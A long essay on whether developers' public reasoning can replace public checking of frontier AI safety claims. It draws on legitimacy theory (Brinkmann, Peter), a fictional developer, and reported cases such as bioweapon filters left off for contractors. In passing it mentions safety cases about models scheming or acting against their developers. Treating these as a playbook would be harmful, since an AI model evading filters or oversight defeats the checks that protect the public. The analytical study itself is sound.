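# Whether public justification can replace public verification of safety claims for high-stakes AI

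## What the public is told and what it cannot check

Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, publish documents arguing that a new model is safe enough to release. A typical one, which the industry calls a system card, lists the company's tests, the model's scores and the protections around it, and then makes a safety claim, which is a statement that an AI system's risk in a stated use is below a stated or implied level. Governments and customers rely on such claims, and a false one may harm people who have never used the model.

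Outsiders can seldom check developers' safety claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, though it accepts that companies sometimes have to keep trade secrets. In most machine-learning research, the more that depends on a result, the more firmly other researchers expect to be able to rerun the experiment. The reverse is true of safety claims, which Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call an "evidential inversion" in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Anyone can repeat a standard test of image recognition, because the code, the trained model and the test set are public, but a claim that outside experts found a model gave no dangerous help with weapons usually reaches the public as a few paragraphs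 of prose.

Public verification means that members of the public can check a safety claim by examining the evidence themselves or repeating the tests. Public justification means that those who decide give reasons that the people affected could accept, whether or not those people can check the facts. Political philosophers developed public justification as an account of legitimacy, the moral right to exercise power. *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* (Brinkmann, 2023) summarizes this family of theories as holding that power is legitimate if and only if its exercise can be justified to every reasonable person. Brinkmann also notes that justifiability, unlike knowledge, does not require truth. So a developer could give reasons that every reasonable citizen would accept and still be wrong about its model.

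### An invented release

Suppose a company called Tarn trains a new model, announces that it gives unskilled people no serious help in causing mass harm, and opens it to anyone with an internet connection. Tarn publishes the announcement with a forty-page report, cut down from a much longer internal one. The report includes the test scores but not the test questions. Readers learn in a single sentence that a government agency ran a classified test and raised no objection. Tarn has blacked out most of the pages on training and summarises the views of a panel of unnamed biologists.

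Tarn is fictional, but real developers face nearly the same question. In the September 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked whether the model could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The company found this "difficult to say with full confidence", so it assumed the model could. It rated the risk "low, but still not negligible" because of the model's protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests as they arrive.

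A claim like Tarn's can therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge to help, or that it has the knowledge but its safeguards stop it from helping. The difference matters more as models improve. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents a single underlying model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is for all users, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. A verdict on Fable applies to the model together with its safeguards, and Tarn's claim is likewise about the model as released, including its filters.

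### Four questions inside one decision

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, argue that a safety claim is a statement of fact once somebody has settled what counts as safe enough. In their example, an engineer can measure whether a lift's cables are a hundred times stronger than any load requires, but whether they ought to be a thousand times stronger before anyone calls the lift safe is a value judgement that no measurement will settle. Vishwarupe and colleagues, by contrast, class "safe enough" claims as normative, because people use them to argue for a release. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because it depends on whether the threshold is public. Tarn has not stated one, so its phrase "no serious help" combines a value judgement with a factual finding, and a critic cannot tell which to dispute.

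The philosopher Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, divides the matter differently. He argues that power must serve a good purpose, be used in the right way, and be held by those with the right to use it. Neither work proposes a four-part scheme, but together they divide Tarn's decision into four questions: how much risk is acceptable, what the facts are, what procedure Tarn followed, and who had the right to decide.

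A citizen who knows no biology may have as good a view on acceptable risk as Tarn does, provided Tarn says where it drew the line. Developers do not always make the line clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, which had covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its newest model had not crossed this line, but complained that readers could not tell how high a score would have counted as crossing it.

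The factual questions are what help the model gives, to whom, and how often the filters fail. The procedural questions are whether Tarn tested the version it released, followed its own rules, and heard internal objections.

Lazar grounds the right to decide in authorisation by the people subject to the power, typically through democratic processes. Tarn has the ordinary legal freedom of a company to sell a product. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) assume that powers the law already confers need no fresh authorisation, while new relations of power do. They write about systems used to decide who gets a loan or a job, and do not consider the release of a general-purpose model. But if Tarn's decision exposes a whole population to a risk that no product of its kind carried before, there is a fair case for counting it as a new relation of power.

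Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, Tarn could be right about the biology and still have had no right to decide alone.

Popularity does not settle any of them either. Stone and Mittelstadt separate legitimacy in the moral sense from the public's belief that power is rightful, which social scientists, following Max Weber, often also call legitimacy. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri 2024) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief of this sort. This belief is better called perceived legitimacy, because a company can have it without being legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt give the examples of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which the public regarded as upstanding until their misconduct came out. Companies need public support to keep operating, so the threat of losing perceived legitimacy can push them to behave better. But a poll in which four in five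 people trusted Tarn would be evidence of what those people believed, and would leave open whether Tarn had the right to release the model. Public justification also differs from approval, because it concerns reasons that people could accept, whatever they think at the time.

### The evidence and who can see it

In the Tarn case the evidence divides roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Question it bears on | Who sees it in full |
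|---|---|---|
| Published test scores | The facts | Everyone |
| Test questions and grading rules | The facts, especially whether the scores measure real danger | Tarn and the firms that wrote the tests |
| Classified government test | The facts | Officials with clearance |
| Training details | The facts and the procedure | Tarn's staff |
| Expert judgement | The facts, and sometimes where to set the threshold | The experts and Tarn |
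| Internal rules, logs and minutes | The procedure | Tarn's staff, perhaps an outside reviewer |
| Laws, licences and the company's charter | The right to decide | Mostly everyone |

Even the information in the top row is harder to check than it seems. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company treats anything above 0.80 as notable. To know what those scores imply about a real attacker, a reader would need the tasks, the grading rules and some knowledge of virology. Anthropic also says that the results of another published test, on evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders, may be a poor guide to whether the designs would work in a laboratory. Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that when developers claim outside experts found no dangerous uplift (extra help beyond what an attacker could get elsewhere), they almost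 never publish the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold. Some of this material is dangerous, and the researchers accept that even confidential review may not be feasible for certain weapons tests.

Classification can keep evidence from the developer as well as from the public. In October 2024 President Biden called on the US Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes the risk hard for a private firm to evaluate alone. The company worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, to build a filter for nuclear questions. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*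 says that the agency had to withhold some classified information and the company had to protect its users' data, so they checked the filter on hundreds of artificial test cases generated from the agency's example prompts.

Expert judgement is hard to check because there are few experts and they disagree. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero on a scale of four. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB stands for chemical and biological), outside reviewers examined the published evidence and agreed that the model probably could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. They objected that this conclusion relied on perhaps fewer than ten experts. Competent outsiders can use a system card to test the reasoning and find where the evidence is thin,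 but they have to take the ratings as given. A reviewer with private access can see more. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluation group METR lists among its evidence a version of an Anthropic report that included five passages missing from the public one.

### Safety cases

Engineers use a standard method, the safety case, to connect evidence to a safety claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The method entered formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

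Tarn's safety case would have its public claim at the top and several narrower claims underneath. These are that Tarn has identified the kinds of help that would matter to an attacker, that its tests drew out the best the model can do, so the scores are not misleadingly low, that the filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, and that nobody can reach the model without going through them. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, and if any of them fails, the claim at the top loses its support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure in its chapter on models that might act against their developer's intentions, with eight numbered claims, several of them subdivided. This structure helps outsiders even when they cannot see everything. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers publish the argument's structure,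 assumptions and thresholds, and that they say when they are withholding evidence and explain what part it plays. A reader of Tarn's report could then see, for example, that the claim about the filters rests entirely on the classified test.

Even a safety case published in full would give only fallible knowledge. Kaas and Habli mean by this that a person can know a system is safe through a reliable process, although the same sort of process will sometimes lead to a false conclusion. This is partly because a safety case argues from evidence to what is likely, so a new fact can undo it, whereas a valid mathematical proof from true axioms cannot have a false conclusion. Kaas and Habli give the example of software that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator, which may be acceptably safe in one hospital with trained staff and unsafe in another. AI makes the problem worse because its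 developers do not fully specify how it will behave, cannot read its reasoning from the network's inner layers, and cannot foresee every setting in which people will use a general-purpose system.

The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on traffic from contractors who rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges without the filters. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no record existed that might have alerted anyone. In February 2026, while the filters were still off for these contractors, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk very low. The report had not considered the contractor platforms, so a reader could have followed its argument line by line and found nothing wrong. Anthropic has since revised the rating to low. It searched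 the old conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, and it thinks the lapse is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. But it also wrote of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Tarn is not certain of the claim either, so it would be unreasonable for the public to demand certainty. The public can still reasonably ask how well the evidence supports the claim and whether anyone would notice if it were false.

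### Secrecy, complexity and inscrutability

Lazar traces the opacity of computer systems to three sources. Some systems are secret. The company behind COMPAS, a program that American courts use to help decide whom to detain before trial, keeps its algorithm proprietary. Many systems are too complex for any one person to understand fully, even when nothing is hidden. And systems that learn from data are often inscrutable. They weigh relations among enormous numbers of variables in ways that follow no pattern a human analyst would recognise, so researchers can see that such a system works but cannot explain why.

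Lazar writes about systems that make decisions about people, and goes on to discuss what explanations the powerful owe. The same obstacles of secrecy, complexity and inscrutability stand between a reader and Tarn's safety claim, and each needs a different remedy. Tarn could end the secrecy by publishing its test questions and training records, if that were safe, but the system would be just as complex. Anthropic's contractor gap was a failure of complexity, since it involved one setting among a great many, and the company's own staff missed it for eleven months. The model would also still be inscrutable. Even if all of it were on a public server, nobody could read through its billions of numbers and find out whether it contains the knowledge needed to culture a pathogen. They would have to test it, as Tarn did, and argue from the results.

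### What a person could find out

Saying that the public "cannot check" a claim needs a more exact sense, and Brinkmann supplies one. A person has accessible knowledge of whether something is so if two conditions hold:

1. if it is true, the person can feasibly come to know that it is true;
2. if it is false, the person can feasibly come to know that it is false.

"Feasibly" means that the person could realistically follow some course of inquiry that would end in knowledge. Brinkmann leaves open what knowledge is, so any of the usual theories will fit. The person does not have to know the thing already, or even believe it.

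The second condition is harder for Tarn's readers to meet. Suppose the filters leak and Tarn has not noticed. The forty pages would be identical, and a conscientious reader would be just as reassured. On most accounts of knowledge, this undermines the first condition too. If the report would have persuaded its readers either way, reading it is a poor way to find out whether the claim is true, even when it is.

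Brinkmann's examples show that whether knowledge counts as accessible depends on what "feasibly" means. Brinkmann does not know the capital of the Gambia but could easily look it up, so that knowledge is accessible. Quantum mechanics is not, given Brinkmann's training and abilities, although we can imagine a possible world where Brinkmann masters it. Betty is an intermediate case. She studied some economics as an undergraduate and has not kept up, but with time she could refresh her knowledge and work out the effects of a minimum wage. Whether that counts as accessible to her depends on the feasibility standard, meaning how much time and effort it is fair to assume.

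Brinkmann does not discuss AI, but Tarn's report contains a parallel to each example. Readers can look up its published scores as easily as the capital of the Gambia. Betty, or someone with an old biology degree and a few free weeks, could work out what the scores imply about an attacker's chances. Most readers will not master the workings of the model, just as Brinkmann will not master quantum mechanics. The classified test differs because even the ablest virologist in the country cannot see the results without clearance. It still fails Brinkmann's criterion, because an ordinary reader has no realistic way to find the answer.

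## Whether legitimate power must be knowable as legitimate

Ordinary readers of Tarn's report cannot find out what the classified test showed, but the release might still be legitimate. Suppose the government's testers did careful work, the filters work, and the model does far more good than harm. Some philosophers would say that Tarn then had the right to release it, whether or not outsiders could tell. Others doubt that power can be legitimate if the people under it cannot tell that it is.

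They disagree about knowable legitimacy, meaning legitimacy that any person of average abilities could feasibly recognise. Brinkmann calls this "transparency" and treats it as a test for theories of legitimacy. A theory passes if an ordinary observer could always find out whether a use of power is legitimate under it. The observer does not have to believe the theory. For example, someone who thinks total welfare has nothing to do with legitimacy could still work out whether a policy increases total welfare.

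Peter (2020), in *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, defended a weak demand that legitimate power be knowable as legitimate, and Brinkmann argues that good theories of legitimacy will probably fail any strong version of that demand. Both write about political power, not AI, so their arguments apply to a company like Tarn only to the extent that it exercises power over people who never agreed to bear the risk.

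### Facts, beliefs and wills

Peter sorts theories by what they base legitimacy on. On a fact-based account, a decision is legitimate because it is what ought to happen, whatever anyone believes. On a belief-based account, it is legitimate because it follows from well-justified beliefs about what ought to happen. On a will-based account, it is legitimate because it deals properly with citizens' wants, which may conflict. She classes theories of consent, democratic participation and public justification as will-based, including the theory of the American philosopher John Rawls, from whom most theories of public justification descend.

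Three versions of Tarn illustrate the differences, assuming for simplicity that the release should go ahead if and only if the filters work. The first tests thoroughly, and its filters work. The second runs the same tests and gets the same results, but its filters have a leak that no available test would have found. The third skips the tests and puts an older model's scores in its report, but its filters happen to work.

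| Account | Careful and right | Careful but wrong | Careless but lucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-based | Legitimate | Illegitimate | Legitimate |
| Belief-based | Legitimate | Legitimate | Illegitimate |
| Will-based | Depends on the citizens | Depends on the citizens | Depends on the citizens |

### The accessibility objection

Peter's accessibility objection targets fact-based accounts of legitimacy. Her example, which Prendergast (2023) quotes in *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens*, concerns Article 50, the clause of the European Union's treaty under which Britain gave notice that it was leaving. In her scenario, Parliament stumbles through haphazard decisions and ends up revoking the notice, and people who voted to leave in 2016 protest in large numbers. The scenario also assumes that Britain ought to have stayed. A fact-based theorist has to call the decision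 legitimate, although nobody at the time could judge with any authority that it was right.

Peter thinks this verdict is mistaken because of what legitimacy is for. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The main function of legitimacy is to settle what to do.
2. A property cannot settle what to do if nobody can tell whether a decision has it.
3. So at least one citizen must have access to whatever makes a decision legitimate.
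4. Facts about what ought to happen can lie beyond everyone's reach.
5. So those facts cannot, by themselves, be what makes a decision legitimate.

She calls the requirement that at least one citizen have access the access constraint. The word "settle" matters because not every moral property has this function. Hollebrandse (2025), in *Democracy, Legitimacy and Expertise*, a thesis on the book of the same title that Peter (2023) developed from the article, explains that some properties, such as rightness, only orient deliberation. People can aim at the right answer without being sure they have found it, so it does little harm if they sometimes cannot tell what is right. But if nobody can tell whether a decision is legitimate, the argument over it continues.

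Peter's earlier paper, *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (2019), describes a case in which luck looks even less like legitimacy. A flight attendant panics during an emergency and yells random instructions, which happen to get everyone off the plane. The passengers were lucky to obey, but Peter denies that the attendant had legitimate authority over them, because such authority requires some ability to identify what the passengers have reason to do. The careless but lucky Tarn is in the same position as the attendant.

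A fact-based theorist could add that the facts make a decision legitimate provided that somebody can know them. That would deal with Article 50 and with lucky Tarn, but Hollebrandse reports a further argument from the book that blocks this reply. Peter holds that a theory of legitimacy should imply the same verdict on two situations in which a government makes the same decision and everything that anyone could judge is the same, even if the decision is right in one and wrong in the other.

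That is much more contentious than the point about luck. It means that the careful Tarn with the hidden leak had as much right to release its model as the careful Tarn without one. If an attacker used the leak to harm someone, she might accept that Tarn was not to blame and still insist that it had no right to expose her to that harm. Anyone who finds that reasonable has a reason to keep the facts in the theory, even when nobody can discover them.

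Peter's access constraint is also very weak, because one citizen is enough to satisfy it. In Tarn's case, the officials who ran the classified test are citizens. If one of them knows enough to judge the release, the constraint is met even if the other citizens know nothing. The constraint therefore rules out power that is rightful by accident but still allows secrecy.

Secrecy could still cause a failure if it divided the evidence. Suppose the officials know what the model can do but not how well the filters work, while Tarn knows about the filters but has not seen the test results. There may then be nobody who can assess the whole case for the release. A similar division arose between Anthropic and the government over the nuclear filter. Tarn would need at least one person, or one group working together, with access to both the test results and the evidence about the filters.

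### Peter's hybrid and Prendergast's reply

Belief-based accounts satisfy the access constraint, because whoever holds a belief can examine the grounds for it. Peter favours these accounts wherever somebody has what the 2023 book calls cognitive authority, a sufficiently superior grasp of what should be done. According to Hollebrandse, such a person must have a robust and coherent body of evidence, be competent on the question, and be identifiable to others as an authority on it. Peter accepts that people rarely meet all three conditions in ordinary politics.

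Will-based accounts have the opposite problem, because citizens may want things that are plainly wrong. Peter's examples are separating small children from their families at the American border and refusing a harmless vaccine against a highly contagious disease. She thinks such decisions are wrong no matter who wants them, so a theory based on wills alone allows too many arbitrary decisions. On her hybrid account, a legitimate decision follows cognitive authority where someone has it, and otherwise must deal properly with the wills of the citizens. In one of her examples, as Hollebrandse summarizes it, a whole town has chosen a design for a new bridge when an expert engineer warns that it would be unsafe, and the townspeople ought to defer to the engineer.

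Tarn's unnamed panel of biologists does badly by this standard. Nobody outside Tarn can identify its members as authorities. Even if Tarn named them, they would be authorities only on pathogens, whereas cognitive authority in Peter's sense covers what should be done, including how much risk is acceptable. Under the hybrid, the decision therefore goes back to the citizens, whom Tarn never consulted. An elected legislature that had debated and licensed the release would do better by this standard.

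Prendergast objects that Peter assumes that facts about what ought to happen are independent of anyone's attitudes. Many philosophers think such facts depend on what people already care about, once they have reasoned well and corrected their false beliefs. If so, a fact-based account turns into a kind of will-based account, because citizens' wills determine the facts.

Prendergast also uses this idea to answer the worry about arbitrariness. Most people who refuse vaccines care about their own health and their children's. They are usually misinformed or have not thought through what their commitments imply, so their own commitments give them reason to vaccinate. Someone with no such reason would have to know all the facts, reason perfectly and still not care. The stock example in philosophy is an "ideally coherent" Caligula who wants only to maximise suffering. Followers of Hume allow that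 such a person is possible and followers of Kant tend to deny it, but Prendergast says that we do not generally suppose our fellow citizens are like that.

This is a good defence of wills as the source of legitimacy, but it makes legitimacy harder to know. Suppose Ana, a citizen, opposes Tarn's release. On Prendergast's view, she may have reason to accept it by her own standards, because she would accept it if she were fully informed. But some of that information is in a classified file she will never see. Wills looked more accessible than facts because people generally know what they want, and that advantage disappears when the relevant will is the one Ana would have after reading the file. Informed wills would also sort the three Tarns as the fact-based account does, since a fully informed Ana would accept the lucky Tarn and reject the careful one with the leak.

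### Anthony's war and Smith's college

Brinkmann's paper opens with a case that seems to favour Peter's side. Anthony's country conscripts him to fight in a war. He searches diligently for evidence that the war is justified but finds none. The war is in fact just, but only the country's top politicians and diplomats know why, and they keep the reason secret. Anthony has no information from which he could construct a moral argument for the war, which is a deeper problem than disagreeing with his government. Brinkmann calls forcing him to fight "morally troubling, to say the least".

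Brinkmann nevertheless gives two arguments that legitimacy can be unknowable. The direct one starts from a premise that most theorists accept, that extreme injustice makes power illegitimate. Ordinary people sometimes cannot detect extreme injustice, so they sometimes cannot detect illegitimacy.

The case for hidden injustice rests partly on a story adapted from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan. Smith, a talented student of colour from a working-class family, enters an elite college where tutors treat him more harshly than his peers and classmates demean him. The dean sees this as tough love and banter. Smith's marks fall, he drops out, and everyone, perhaps including Smith, concludes that he lacked the talent. He has suffered an injustice that the people around him could not have recognised. Brinkmann adds that some injustices build up across a whole group, and nobody could see them without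 serious statistical work.

Brinkmann uses history to answer the possible objection that large-scale injustice, at least, is obvious. Past societies rested on slavery, colonial exploitation and rigid hierarchy, and some of their members, with ordinary minds, could not have known that this was unjust. If even extreme injustice may be permissible when it prevents something worse, as a critic might also reply, an observer's task becomes harder, because they would have to know both that a practice was extremely unjust and that it was unnecessary.

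Tarn's case could have the same structure. Exposing millions of people to a serious risk of mass harm without their agreement might well count as a grave injustice. If the filters leaked and nobody had noticed, nobody would know that Tarn was exposing people to this risk.

However, this argument shows that illegitimacy can be hidden, and a defender of Tarn must show that power can be legitimate without people being able to know it. The argument is enough for Brinkmann, because knowable legitimacy requires that people could detect both legitimacy and illegitimacy, so one failure refutes it. To help Tarn, someone would have to add that if grave injustice can go unseen, people looking at a just institution often cannot rule out such injustice, and so cannot know that the institution is legitimate. This is plausible but awkward for Tarn, because it gives Ana a standing reason to doubt any release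 whose evidence she cannot see, even one that is in order.

The indirect argument concerns criticism. What people can find out depends on their place in society, which existing power largely determines. Brinkmann imagines a capitalist society in which most people suffer from false consciousness, so that they accept rationalisations of an unjust order and some cannot even imagine a basic criticism of it. (A socialist society with the reverse illusions would also work.) If nothing could be unjust unless those people could discover that it was, the order would be safe from criticism because it had shaped their minds so thoroughly. Brinkmann thinks the same holds for legitimacy. When radical feminists object that men hold illegitimate power over women, their charge makes sense even if some people in the society cannot see its force.

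This seems right, and it matters for developers. If facts that the public could not discover never counted against a release, then the better a company hid its failures, the safer it would be from the charge of illegitimacy. Requiring that legitimacy be knowable does not necessarily rule out secrecy, though people who dislike secret evidence may be drawn to the requirement because they expect it to. A theory on which a release is legitimate whenever the company has published forty pages would meet the requirement, since anyone can count pages, and so would a theory on which a release is legitimate only if the company has published all its evidence.

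### What it takes to settle a question

Brinkmann then turns to Peter's claim that legitimacy settles what to do, and tries out five meanings of "settled". For this purpose Brinkmann strengthens her objection from access for one citizen to access for any ordinary observer, and says so in a note.

| If it is settled what we should do, then ... | Brinkmann's objection |
|---|---|
| what we should do will not foreseeably change | A policy or government can gain or lose legitimacy as conditions change |
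| further deliberation is pointless | Calling an institution legitimate does not end the conversation, and it is not clear why it should |
| we know what we should do | This assumes the point in dispute, because whatever we know we could feasibly come to know |
| our reasons favour a single course of action | This helps only if people can have no reasons that they could not discover, which a sceptic about knowable legitimacy will probably deny |
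| we have agreed on what should be done or what we will do | This leads to a separate argument about coordination |

Brinkmann also denies that legitimacy's only function is to settle disputes. University grades record the merit of work, but they also guide and encourage students. If they only recorded merit, one could infer that marking should be anonymous, but because they do more, the inference fails. Likewise, if people use the idea of legitimacy both to settle disputes and to criticise the powerful, its role in settling disputes is not enough to show that legitimacy must always be knowable. Peter says only that legitimacy "primarily" settles what to do, which leaves room for this reply.

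The objections in the table are fair, but they leave out an ordinary way of settling disputes. A court judgment settles a dispute in that the parties stop fighting and act on it, even if they still think it mistaken. For that to work, they have to be able to tell that a proper court has ruled, but not that it ruled correctly. If legitimacy settles things in this way, ordinary people still need to be able to tell something, but it could be whether the decision-maker had authority rather than whether the decision was correct.

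The argument about coordination goes back to Allen Buchanan. An institution can do more and meets less resistance when people give it their moral support rather than merely put up with it. The support has to converge, since rival institutions that divided the loyalty of one population would get in each other's way. Brinkmann builds on this in what the paper calls the meta-coordination argument. A legitimate institution must be able to operate effectively, and for that it needs coordinated moral support. People can coordinate their moral support only on a conception of legitimacy that they can apply for themselves, so legitimacy has to be knowable.

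Brinkmann's reply depends on what "effectively" means. If an institution is effective when it achieves its aims fairly reliably, it does not need moral support, because self-interest, habit, acquiescence and fear are often enough. If effectiveness means securing deeper social stability, moral support may well be necessary, but then it is no longer clear that every legitimate government has to be effective. A feminist politician might think ending patriarchy is worth some loss of stability, and Brinkmann sees no reason to call her government illegitimate for that reason.

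The argument is even weaker for a company. Tarn could sell its model to a hundred million customers who find it useful and have never asked whether Tarn had the right to release it. A developer that does need moral support can get it just by seeming legitimate. Brinkmann remarks that people sometimes give moral support to evil institutions.

### From public justification to knowable legitimacy

Theorists of public justification have a special reason to care about all this. In an appendix, Brinkmann shows how three of their common commitments lead to knowable legitimacy:

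- **Public justification.** A use of power is legitimate if and only if it is justifiable to every reasonable person.
- **Common knowledge.** If a use of power is justifiable to one person, it is also justifiable to that person that it is justifiable to everyone.
- **Reflexivity.** The principle of public justification is itself justifiable to everyone.

Brinkmann draws the common-knowledge premise from Rawls, for whom a public reason is one that everyone can accept, that everyone knows everyone can accept, and so on upwards. The derivation, with Tarn's release in place of Brinkmann's "scheme of exercising power" and Ana as the reasonable person, goes like this:

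1. The release is legitimate. (Assumption.)
2. So the release is justifiable to Ana. (From 1 and public justification.)
3. If the release is justifiable to Ana, then it is justifiable to Ana that the release is justifiable to everyone. (Common knowledge.)
4. So it is justifiable to Ana that the release is justifiable to everyone. (From 2 and 3.)
5. It is justifiable to Ana that if the release is justifiable to everyone, it is legitimate. (Reflexivity.)
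6. So it is justifiable to Ana that the release is legitimate. (From 4 and 5.)
7. So Ana can feasibly come to know that the release is legitimate. (From 1 and 6.)

The argument relies on two further assumptions. The step to line 6 requires that if two claims are justifiable to Ana, whatever follows from them is also justifiable to her. The step to line 7 requires that if something is both true and justifiable to a person, that person could feasibly come to know it.

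The derivation covers only legitimate releases. Knowable legitimacy also requires that Ana could find out if a release is illegitimate, and Brinkmann presumes that a parallel argument exists for this case. It is hard to see how that argument would go, because the principle of public justification makes a release illegitimate if even one reasonable person could not accept it. Ana may never have met that person or heard the objection. The missing argument also matters more to the public, because it would show that people can detect illegitimate releases.

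Suppose someone defends the release as publicly justified by the classified test but admits that Ana can never know this. Line 7 is then false, so the defender must reject a premise. They cannot reject public justification, because that is the theory they are defending. Rejecting reflexivity, as Gerald Gaus and some other theorists do, would not help, because Ana could accept the whole theory of public justification and still be unable to see the file. The defender must therefore reject common knowledge and say that everyone would accept the classified result as a reason if they saw it, even though hardly anyone can see it and so hardly anyone can tell that others have reason to accept the release. The defender could keep line 3 by taking "justifiable" to mean "justifiable to someone who has read the file", but then line 7 would not follow, because Ana cannot read the file.

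Public justification loses much of its value if people cannot know when it has been achieved. Rawls wanted people who disagree about religion and morals to live together under terms that each could see the others had reason to accept. Kevin Vallier, another theorist of public justification, values public rules because they let people trust one another, and warns that the principle "cannot do us much good" if nobody can discern what satisfies it. Without common knowledge, only the people who hold the safety evidence, whose power is in question, can say what everyone would accept on reading it. Theorists who allow secret justifications also lose an advantage over instrumentalists, who hold that power is legitimate when it produces good results. A standard objection to instrumentalism is that the public often cannot tell whether power does produce good results, and a similar objection would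 apply to secret justifications.

A less demanding defense of Tarn rests the release on reasons that are already public. Tarn might say that a competent agency tested the model, that the law makes Tarn pay for any harm, and that a regulator can order it to withdraw the model. If those things are true, and every reasonable person could accept them as sufficient, we can keep all three premises. Ana could then learn that the release is legitimate without knowing whether the model is safe, because the derivation is about legitimacy, not pathogens or filters. But on this defense the release would remain legitimate even if the filters leaked, and reasonable people may not agree that "an agency tested it" is enough.

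### Being in the right and being owed acceptance

Tarn's defenders might hope to conclude from Brinkmann that a release the public cannot check could in fact be legitimate, and that Tarn may therefore demand that the public accept it. Brinkmann's arguments make the first conclusion credible, at least for anyone who thinks that hidden facts can affect legitimacy, but they give much less support to the second.

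The gap depends partly on what legitimacy includes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), some philosophers, including Rawls, use the word mainly for justified coercion, while others, such as Joseph Raz, use it for an authority that people have a duty to obey. William Edmundson holds that a legitimate state is justified in issuing commands, but that people have a duty to obey them only if further conditions hold. Brinkmann's main argument assumes only the minimum on which these writers can agree, a liberty-right to coerce. Someone with a liberty-right does no wrong by using it, but the right does not give other people a duty to cooperate. *Review Of "An Instrumentalist Theory Of Political Legitimacy" By M. Brinkmann* (2025) notes that Brinkmann's later book also allows for legitimacy without authority or a duty to obey. If Tarn has only a liberty-right,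 Ana may still protest, boycott the product and lobby for a ban.

Brinkmann does consider the stronger right, and thinks that people can be under someone's authority without being able to know it. In Brinkmann's example, a radical feminist government that is dismantling patriarchy might have the right to make law and to have its laws obeyed, and so might create duties even for sexists who deny that it should exist. Brinkmann claims only that this is possible and sometimes happens, not that it is the normal relation between rulers and ruled or that there is nothing regrettable about it.

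Even so, the example is a poor model for Tarn. The sexists' own prejudice prevents them from recognising the government's authority, and it would do so even if the government showed them every fact. Ana's obstacle is a file that other people have closed to her. She resembles Anthony, who searched diligently but found no answer because his leaders kept their reasons secret. His government may have been right to fight the war, but it would still be strange for the government to blame him for doubting that when it had made sure he had no other evidence to judge by.

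A demand for acceptance also gives Ana no information, because a Tarn with leaking filters could make the same demand, probably sincerely. Brinkmann's point that legitimacy can be hidden therefore doesn't help Tarn in an argument with her. It is consistent with Tarn being in the right, but also with Tarn being in the wrong without anyone having noticed.

Being right would not give Tarn authority over Ana in any case. Peter quotes a question from the philosopher David Estlund: "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" She also discusses Stephen Darwall's example of a financial expert who knows how you should save for retirement. You would be foolish to ignore the expert's advice, but it is not an order. Peter thinks expertise can ground authority when a directive makes a reason people already had apply to a particular action. For instance, drivers already have reason to keep to the same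 side of the road as each other, so a ruling that everyone must drive on the left gives them reason to drive on the left. It is hard to find such a reason for accepting Tarn's release. People need some common rule about which models companies may release, but a company that decides its own case has not supplied one.

People can sometimes be obliged to accept a decision they cannot check. Peter describes two people in a conflict who do not know which of them is right. They can appoint an arbitrator and hold themselves to the result without believing that it favors the person who was right. Ana might likewise be obliged to accept the decisions of a regulator that she and her fellow citizens had set up to judge releases, even if it kept some of its evidence secret. The agency that tested Tarn's model raised no objection, but nobody had appointed either it or Tarn to decide on her behalf.

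## How much the public can be expected to find out

Whether Ana could tell that Tarn had the right to release its model depends on how much time, skill and access we assume she has. A feasibility standard sets those assumptions. A very strict standard assumes so little that hardly anything about the model counts as knowable, while a very generous one assumes so much that nearly everything does, including things no real voter will learn. Theorists of public justification face a similar choice when they decide which reasons to attribute to a citizen. Many of them imagine a citizen who is better informed than real ones, which they call idealisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, they disagree about how much idealisation is right.

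### Time, skill, secrecy and gaps in the science

Ana might fail to learn something about the release because she lacks the time or skill, because somebody is keeping it secret, or because nobody knows it. Reading forty pages takes an evening, but comparing them with other companies' reports might take weeks. Working out what a virology score implies takes training. The classified test and the blacked-out pages are secret.

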